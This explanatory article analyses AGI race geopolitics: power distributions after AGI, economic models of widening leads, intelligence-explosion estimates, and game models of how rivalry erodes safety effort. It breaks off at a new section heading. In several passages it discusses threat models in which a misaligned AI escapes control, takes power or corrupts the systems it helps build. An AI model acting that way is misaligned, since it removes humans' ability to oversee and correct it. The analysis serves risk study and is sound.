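# Who holds power after an AGI race, and whether dangerous AI is then built or controlled

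## The two forecasts and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and many executives and politicians describe the effort as a race, most often between the United States and China. A forecast of what happens after someone reaches AGI has two parts. The first is who holds power. A single state or company might be able to overrule everyone else, several might limit one another's power, or an AI system might escape human control and become the most powerful actor itself. The second is how likely people are, under each distribution of power, to build or hold back dangerous AI, meaning AI that could escape its developers' control, enable mass harm, or let a small group seize power. The two parts belong together because anyone who wants to prevent dangerous AI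 has to work through whoever holds power at the time.

### AGI and the race to build it

People disagree about where AGI begins. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), sets a higher threshold, requiring AGI to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) still describes a lack of clarity about how to measure general intelligence.

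The forecast depends partly on where the bar for AGI is set, because some people think AGI has more or less arrived. When OpenAI launched the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on about that time as when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The model had scored 99.9% on a test of how efficiently AI learns in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, called this meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. If the bar is low enough, AGI can arrive without giving anyone command over others, so a forecaster who uses that bar will rate a single winner unlikely for that reason alone.

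Most arguments for a single winner are about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) point out in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that some writers use the term for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds, and others for AI that surpasses all of humanity combined. AGI matters to these arguments because it could lead to superintelligence. Once AI can do the research that improves AI, each advance might speed up the next, a process called an intelligence explosion. A small lead might then grow into a very large one.

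Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing when its decisions about advanced AI are mainly meant to reach AGI faster than others. They add that a race needs a goal that ends it. Countries compete over economic output, for example, but there is no "GDP race" because no level of output ends the competition. They argue that AI competition has such a goal only if powerful AI lets its owner dominate the losers.

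Some analysts doubt that the AI race has a finish line. Like earlier work at RAND, an American policy research organisation, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes five races between nations: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the world's AI ecosystem, to apply AI in military and intelligence work, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. A country could lead in one and trail in another. In Jackson's view, the benefits of reaching AGI first would arrive over time rather than all at once, along with harm from accidents and disruption. A rival that managed the harm better could still come out ahead.

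### What winning would mean

The strongest sense of winning is a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough to achieve "complete world domination". How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, suggests what such a lead might allow. The first project with superintelligence might automate almost the whole economy, quickly build its own army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence, though Forethought calls this speculative.

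A lead can also be decisive in a narrower, economic sense. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses its title to describe a situation in which an early lead in AI widens by itself until the follower cannot compete, unlike a first-mover advantage, which is temporary. Sytsma also distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so. The same distinction applies to a decisive strategic advantage, since a government could hold one and decline to use it, or even share it.

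Bostrom's older term, "singleton", describes a world order. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as one with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. It need not be monolithic; millions of people with conflicting aims could live under it, as they do in a liberal democracy. A decisive strategic advantage is one way to create a singleton, but states could also create one by agreement, without anyone having a lead.

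An outcome is usually called unipolar if a single state, company, coalition or AI system can overrule all others, and multipolar if two or more actors keep enough power that none can overrule the rest. Each term covers a range of outcomes on a single scale. The possibility that Forethought labels "not much" is near one end. In it, competitors soon catch up, the effects of AGI arrive slowly, and existing governments cope. American primacy around 2000 is somewhere in the middle. The United States had no serious economic or ideological rival then, but Matolcsi (2026), in *Pause at least after unipolarity*, doubts that it could easily have stopped China from building advanced AI, given China's nuclear weapons and Russia's possible reaction. Matolcsi expects a stronger and more durable unipolarity, close to a worldwide monopoly on violence, in which countries might keep their sovereignty except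 over military matters and the building of more powerful AI. A world government with authority over everything is even closer to the unipolar end.

So an outcome's place on the scale depends on how far the strongest party can overrule the rest, on which subjects, and for how long. Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose all the nuclear-armed states build superintelligence together, under joint inspection. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, counts this as multipolar because no nation gains a decisive advantage over the others. By Bostrom's definition it could be a singleton, since the joint body might have the last word everywhere. Both labels are accurate because no member can overrule the other members, but together they can overrule everyone outside. Two forecasters could agree about every event in this scenario and still report different odds of a unipolar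 outcome.

### Three dangers that do not move together

"Dangerous AI" covers three kinds of harm. The first is loss of control, in which a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) takes power from people. The second is mass harm by users, in which people maliciously or carelessly use AI to do something like build a biological weapon. The third is a seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to rule everyone else, perhaps permanently. The AI disobeys only in the first case, so better methods for making AI follow instructions would reduce the risk of losing control but could make a seizure of power easier.

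A change in who holds power can lower one danger and raise another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four scenarios. In the first, countries build the means to shut down dangerous AI work and then halt it together. In the second, the US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide. In the third, private companies develop AI under light regulation, much as they do now. In the fourth, great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

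| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Harmful lock-in" includes a lasting global dictatorship, so it is the closest match to a seizure of power. Moving from many lightly regulated companies to one national government project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, raises the risks of war and lock-in, and leaves the risk of loss of control unchanged. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards a halt as the safest course. Someone more optimistic about making AI obedient would fill in the first column differently. The table is still a good reason to distrust any single verdict on whether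 "concentration" is safe.

### Putting the two forecasts together

Let D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₙ stand for the possible distributions of power, and let C stand for a catastrophe that AI, or the struggle over it, causes. Then

P(C) = P(D₁) × P(C | D₁) + P(D₂) × P(C | D₂) + … + P(Dₙ) × P(C | Dₙ)

where P(C | D₁) means the probability of catastrophe given the first distribution. In words: take each distribution, multiply its probability by the probability of catastrophe under it, and add up the products. Where AI itself does the damage, the probability under a given distribution has two steps inside it. Somebody has to build dangerous AI without limits that hold, and disaster then has to follow.

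The sum works only if the distributions do not overlap and together cover every possibility, so a forecaster has to choose where to divide the scale and keep to that choice. A forecaster also has to define a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold at 100 million deaths or something morally comparable. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts only the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and acknowledges that this excludes a global nuclear war. A forecaster can do the sum separately for each of the three dangers, but adding the three totals would count some disasters twice, such as a coup whose leaders then lose control of their own AI.

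There is a gap in the formula as it stands. A catastrophe may come during the race, before any distribution of power has settled. If governments believe that AGI will give its owner a decisive advantage, they have a reason to attack a rival who is close to it, and the belief is enough, whether or not it is true. Bostrom noted a related danger in 2005: an attempt to create a singleton by force, while opponents still have significant power, is risky in itself. Call a catastrophe on the way E, and let the D's stand only for distributions that the world reaches without one. The total becomes

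P(C) = P(E) + P(D₁) × P(C | D₁) + … + P(Dₙ) × P(C | Dₙ)

and the probabilities of the D's now add up to 1 − P(E).

Experts disagree about how large the added term is and what makes it larger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned from several experts, two of whom take opposite views of speed. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long, murky period before AGI, when states misjudge one another's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding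 disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning.

Some forecasts combine the risk of reaching an outcome with the risk that remains once it is reached. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives one probability that the leading project attempts a unipolar outcome and another that the attempt avoids catastrophe, and does the same for multipolar outcomes. This approach leaves no disaster out. But we can't infer from a low chance of surviving a bid for dominance how dangerous a world with one dominant power would be, because the race might account for nearly all of the risk. Danger may also continue after the race, since a distribution of power that looks settled may break down years later.

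### Why the distribution of power could matter

The distribution of power may change four things that affect the chance of catastrophe: the time available for safety work, the ability to stop others, the number of actors able to build dangerous AI, and the checks on whoever holds power.

Time is the most familiar of these. Barnett and Scher argue that racing leaves developers less room to be cautious, research AI safety, or notice signs of danger. A leader far ahead could slow down without falling behind, as could rivals who had agreed to slow down together, but a leader ahead by only a few weeks could not. The value of the extra time depends on what researchers can do with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out two arguments against delay. Results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, and advanced AI may itself do much of the safety research,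 in which case slowing AI down would also slow safety work.

Even a careful developer is not safe if another is reckless. Amadori and colleagues observe that an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could use threats or force to stop every other AI programme. Bostrom thinks all singletons share the ability to solve problems of worldwide coordination, including arms races. Several competing powers would instead have to prevent reckless development by agreement or deterrence. One proposed form of deterrence is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher warn that this works only while each power can see what its rivals are doing and can disrupt their work faster than they can pull ahead.

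The number of capable actors depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology by copying, trade, theft or open release. With more actors, more people might misuse AI, and a joint pause is harder to arrange because more of them can do advanced AI research. A single winner could keep the number down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it unclear whether concentrating the work in one project would improve security, because one project would have fewer systems to protect but might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

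Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of the pressures that badly governed states face today. Such a state may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or face foreign intervention, and its citizens can see that others live better. Forethought tentatively guesses that merging Western AGI efforts into one would be a mistake because it would concentrate power. These concerns weigh against the case for being able to stop others, because if one power were strong enough to shut down everyone else's dangerous AI, nobody could prevent it from building its own.

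### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has seen a world settle after AGI, so nobody can count how often a single winner emerges or how often control fails. The evidence is indirect. Economic models such as Sytsma's show when a lead would grow or shrink, but Sytsma's covers only the distribution of power because it leaves out misuse and loss of control. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study the choices of the United States and China. Other writers reason from military strategy and nuclear history, or consider whether one power or many would be safer. The present race can be observed directly, but it is still at an early stage. Other evidence comes from written scenarios and from crisis exercises, like those that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran with a simulated National Security Advisor. A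 few people have also put explicit probabilities on the outcomes. All of this work depends on assumptions about how much AI will matter. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, for example, treats access to AI as the one factor that overwhelmingly decides which states prevail, and a reader who doubts that assumption has reason to doubt the predictions that depend on it.

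## Economic models of whether a leader pulls away

Technological leads have usually shrunk over time. Britain once dominated machinery manufacturing and the United States dominated semiconductor manufacturing, but Sytsma notes that both leads eroded as rivals imitated the leader and further gains became harder to find. Anyone who expects AGI to produce a single winner through economic growth has to explain why a lead in AI would be different. The usual explanation is that a lead in AI brings faster growth, which in turn widens the lead. Economists can model this feedback loop with equations and work out when it would outweigh imitation, but they have to guess many of the numbers.

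### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson describes a simple version of the loop in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He argues that a country that outgrew all the others could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. This is exponential growth, in which output rises by the same percentage every year. If two economies grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large.

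AGI could break this pattern. A country can already use its output to build more factories, but it cannot build more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce still more output. Davidson argues that this loop would make the growth rate rise, which is called superexponential growth, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up much. The rest of the argument depends on those economists being wrong.

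Davidson illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time since the start, and k is a constant that sets the strength of the feedback. A country's growth rate is k times its current output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose k is 0.01, time is measured in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
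|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

The leader grows by 2% a year at the start and 20% a year by year 45, while the follower's growth rate rises only from 1% to 1.8%. The follower is on the same path, exactly 50 years behind. That delay stays constant, but the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's rises because growth accelerates along the path. Smaller leads work the same way. If two economies both grow by 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times larger.

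The leader's output becomes infinite in year 50 of the equation, which is impossible, so the equation could describe only a limited period. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for the leader to end up with nearly everything, and he finds it plausible that very advanced technology could double it in weeks.

### Four objections

The example treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to pull away alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

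Davidson thinks the leader in AI might pull away from the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, when it led in technology. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and if AI multiplied that ratio by eight, the United States would produce about 70% of the world total. But Britain started from a small share, and its rise took generations. It looks easier for a bloc to pull away, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

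A second problem is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other specialised suppliers. Davidson finds this objection weak. In Davidson's example, the United States has more than half of world output and cuts off trade, and output then falls by two thirds everywhere. The United States would still have more than half of what was left, and if output were doubling every year, or even every week, growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a deal that kept it ahead. But the example assumes that both sides lose about the same share of their output. A leader that needed foreign chip machines more than foreigners needed its AI could fall below half of world output.

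Diffusion is the objection Davidson takes most seriously. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods. AI techniques have also spread this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model, and Davidson thinks that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of a model the leader sells, and take apart the leader's chips and robots.

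The leader's own companies would help spread the technology abroad. AI can supply the thinking, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI companies would make a lot of money by telling, say, German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To keep the technology at home, the American government would have to block sales that made Americans richer, against the companies' wishes.

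How much followers gain by copying the leader's physical technology also depends on how far their AI lags behind the leader's. If the leader's AI makes progress at many times today's pace while engineers elsewhere work at human speed, a product may be obsolete by the time anyone has copied it. If the followers' AI is nearly as good, copying speeds up too.

The last objection is that members of the winning group may not trust each other. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson offers several replies and finds two especially strong. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away.

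Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. The most likely form is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A coup could also lead to such an effort, because a small group that controlled the country through obedient AI could block trade that companies and voters would want. In that case, the seizure of power would come before economic dominance and help cause it.

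### Making a lead permanent

A leader that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and others could catch up. Davidson suggests that it could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so other countries could not catch up with a country that controlled the rest just by copying its technology.

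Whether space could create a lead is less clear. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new energy, especially if other countries saw what was at stake, and its share of output would then stay the same. Its share would grow only if being first or strongest let it claim more than 60%. Davidson thinks this is plausible but does not try to settle the question.

Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the rest of the world, though this is less likely. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, far too much for a company to buy. But a company that started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because capital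 might take about a year to double just after AGI. In a later note, Davidson judged the scenario more plausible because the company would have far better AI by the end of an intelligence explosion than at the start. The company would still have to do this without a government intervening.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

Davidson's argument has one main feedback loop, with imitation as an objection to it. Sytsma's RAND model puts several loops and imitation into the same equations, so either the loops or imitation can dominate. It tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Some versions also track a gap in ordinary capital. Together, these gaps determine the gap in income.

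The most important equation describes the technology gap. In simplified notation, once the leader's initial head start has faded, it is

dT/dt = sT + bD

where T is the technology gap on a logarithmic scale, D is the gap in how much AI the two blocs actually run, and b is the amount the leader learns from running more of it. The term s describes what the technology gap does to itself. If s is negative, imitation shrinks the gap. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve about every five years if nothing else affected it. If s is positive, better AI helps the leader to improve its AI faster, and the gap feeds itself.

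There are three routes to a decisive economic advantage in the model:

- **An intelligence explosion.** If s is positive, the lead eventually grows without limit.
- **A development flywheel.** Wider use of AI produces data that improves it, and better AI leads to wider use. This can widen the lead even while rivals copy the technology, as long as the two effects together outweigh the forces that close the gaps.
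- **A hardware moat.** The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it run more AI, learn more and earn more. A shortage of hardware then protects the leader, because the follower cannot afford to catch up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment. Between 20% and 24% of the runs converged, so the gaps tended to close. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold gap in income, with the highest share after a 24-month head start and fast investment. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but not yet extreme, and the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average after 20 years. A lead that is "decisive" in the model's sense can therefore stay fairly modest for a long time.

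An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Another 80 runs reached that gap through the hardware moat, and only two through the flywheel, which tends to run into hardware shortages as deployment grows. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion took as little as three years.

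Sytsma then tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap if it acted once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's AI research and hardware expansion, for example by restricting its access to chips. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

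| Follower's policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

The right-hand column comes from only about 80 runs, but the contrast is large. Restricting hardware and deployment can break a feedback loop that runs through them, but it does much less against a technology lead that reinforces itself. Acting earlier helped against self-reinforcing technology leads, though even strong denial at an early stage prevented a hundredfold gap only about a quarter of the time.

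### Why the simulation results are not odds

The shares in these results depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs, so they should not be read as a roughly even chance of extreme economic dominance. For each run, a computer drew every uncertain number at random from a range, with every value equally likely. The range for s, the technology gap's effect on itself, was −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of that range is above zero, and in this model any value above zero makes the lead grow without limit. Most runs were therefore set to diverge whatever the other inputs were.

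The top of the range is partly a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that software progress would become three to six times faster once AI did the research, and used four. Sytsma also assumed that half of software progress matters for technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after imitation. These assumptions give about 0.5. If only an eighth remained, the top of the range would be about 0.26, and fewer than half of the draws would be self-reinforcing. Other ranges have even less support. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for how strongly deployment and technology would reinforce each other, and deliberately chose a wide range to explore the possibilities.

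The results are more useful when split by the sign of s. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive s, and 1,942 of those runs, or nearly 80%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative s, only 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a self-reinforcing technology lead, and accepted every other assumption, would get a total of about 13% instead of 50%. The total therefore depends heavily on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, and the model does not estimate how likely that is.

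The model omits loss of control, which matters most in the runs with an intelligence explosion. If the leader lost control of its AI on the way to a hundredfold income gap, the AI would win, but the model would still record a victory for the leader's bloc.

### The case that the gap would close

Sceptics can point to the long record of technological leads that faded, and to several features of Sytsma's model that favour the leader. Its rates of imitation stay the same however large the gap becomes, but a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma acknowledges that if imitation strengthened as the gap grew, fewer runs would diverge, and those that did would end in a very large but limited gap. The model also leaves out alliances and third countries, which might side with the weaker bloc or sell to both.

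Another argument is that an intelligence explosion would stall before it produced a large lead. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss four obstacles. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Research needs computing power for experiments and data for training. Some tasks may be hard to automate, which would make people the bottleneck. Some steps take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

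Among the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion, the evidence is most clearly divided on computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) compares two models. In one, extra research labour can easily make up for a lack of computing power, so an explosion could go ahead. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, extra labour is almost useless without more computing power. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can't, a company with millions of AI researchers would still be limited by its supply of chips, and a rival with as many chips might not fall far behind.

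### How large an intelligence explosion could be

Recent estimates focus on a software explosion, in which AI improves its own programs while the supply of chips stays the same. Chips take years to make, but a company can use better software almost at once. Better software gives the company more or better AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up if the return to research effort, r, is above 1, because growth in the AI workforce then outweighs the rising difficulty. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

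Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the first doubling of software quality would take about 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

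The estimates of r are uncertain, and for two of the three areas the range extends below 1. The data also come from years in which companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a sustained explosion needs two kinds of progress to be fast enough, and that a single measure of progress obscures this. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and it has to do them with less and less computing power. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same stock of chips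 over more work, and the AI workforce does not grow.

Tadepalli measures each requirement as a return that has to be above 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Both estimates have wide margins of error that include values below 1. Both requirements held in 49% of simulation draws, ranging from 0% when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth to 85% in its fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, for much the same reason that Sytsma's shares are not. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, the issue on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

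If an intelligence explosion happens, it may be less extreme than some equations imply. Many models share the form of Davidson's growth equation, in which the curve reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as instant. People or AI systems have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the first cycle took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, there would be infinitely many cycles within four years. But if a cycle can never take less than, say, a week, only a limited number fit into any finite period, and progress cannot become infinite however much each cycle adds.

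Progress could still be faster than exponential, which is all Davidson's argument requires. As long as growth keeps speeding up, a fixed delay between leader and follower amounts to more and more progress. At ten times today's pace, a follower three months behind would lack what now takes two and a half years to achieve. Ord cites this widening gap as a reason to think a winner might take all. However, software progress must eventually slow, and a follower still in the race could then catch up. Before then, the leader would have to gain a longer-lasting advantage than better software, such as factories, control of resources, or the ability to stop its rivals.

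The same speed would make dangerous AI harder to control. It would leave less time for safety work, and Chan and colleagues warn that people would also do less of the research themselves and that a misaligned AI could corrupt the systems it helped to build. The economic route most likely to produce a dominant leader therefore also gives that leader the least time to make its AI safe. A lead built slowly through hardware and investment would allow more time, but it would also give rivals a much better chance of catching up, so it is less likely to leave one power able to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI.

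## Game models of how rivalry affects safety effort

A leader with enough time to make its AI safe might not use that time. Its choice depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and they are making the same calculation about the leader. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. A game model lists the players, their choices, and the payoff each player gets from each combination of choices. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. If two companies both skip safety tests, each may be right that it would lose the race if it were the only one to test.

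These models cover only part of the forecast. Most assume a set of rivals, such as two equal countries or five companies, and calculate how careful those rivals would be. As with Sytsma's simulations, comparisons between cases are more useful than any single figure.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, which is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore causes a disaster 30% of the time.

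A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. Neither knows how capable it or its rival is, only that every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that drops to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because its AI is one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it wins. Each team therefore has an incentive to cut safety. The gain and the loss are equal only when both teams have lowered their safety level to 0.5. The risk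 of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen full safety.

In this version, n teams have capabilities from 0 to µ, and the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When µ is high, ability matters more than skipping precautions, because skipping them adds at most 1 to a team's score. The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 1, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

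| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Extra teams usually raise it, and can lower it only when each team knows just its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and the best team in a large group is unlikely to be weak. When µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. If teams can see one another's capabilities, the same change raises the risk from about 10% to 22%, because with more teams, the top two are more likely to be close together.

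### What rivals know about each other

The table also shows that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team can then see when cutting corners would help it win. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and both know it. The weaker team could score 0.6 by dropping every precaution, so the stronger one cannot go above a safety level of 0.2 without risking its lead. If the capabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the leader could go up to 0.8.

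Knowing a rival's capability can lower or raise the risk compared with knowing only one's own. In the table, it lowers the risk for two moderately hostile teams from 56% to 42%. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The paper calls the effect of a small lead on the chance of winning "decisiveness". A country whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 73% at a decisiveness of 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety raises a country's chance of winning by more.

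Luck also changes the effect of information. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drop their precautions when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

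Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They argue that reliable information might have prevented the race. By contrast, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, everyone could see that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are a weak test of it. The missile case also involves a rapid build-up of weapons, which is not the same as neglecting safety.

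*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the effect of knowing what a rival is doing, as opposed to how capable it is. Two firms are developing a dangerous technology, and each can stop for good while still earning money from what it has built. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither will go beyond a certain limit, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to notice and stop too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes.

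In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster detection does not always help. Each firm would rather see its rival stop first, and a firm loses less by waiting when detection is quick. If the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early. Even faster detection restores it. If they have very little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

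### The choice to accelerate or hold back

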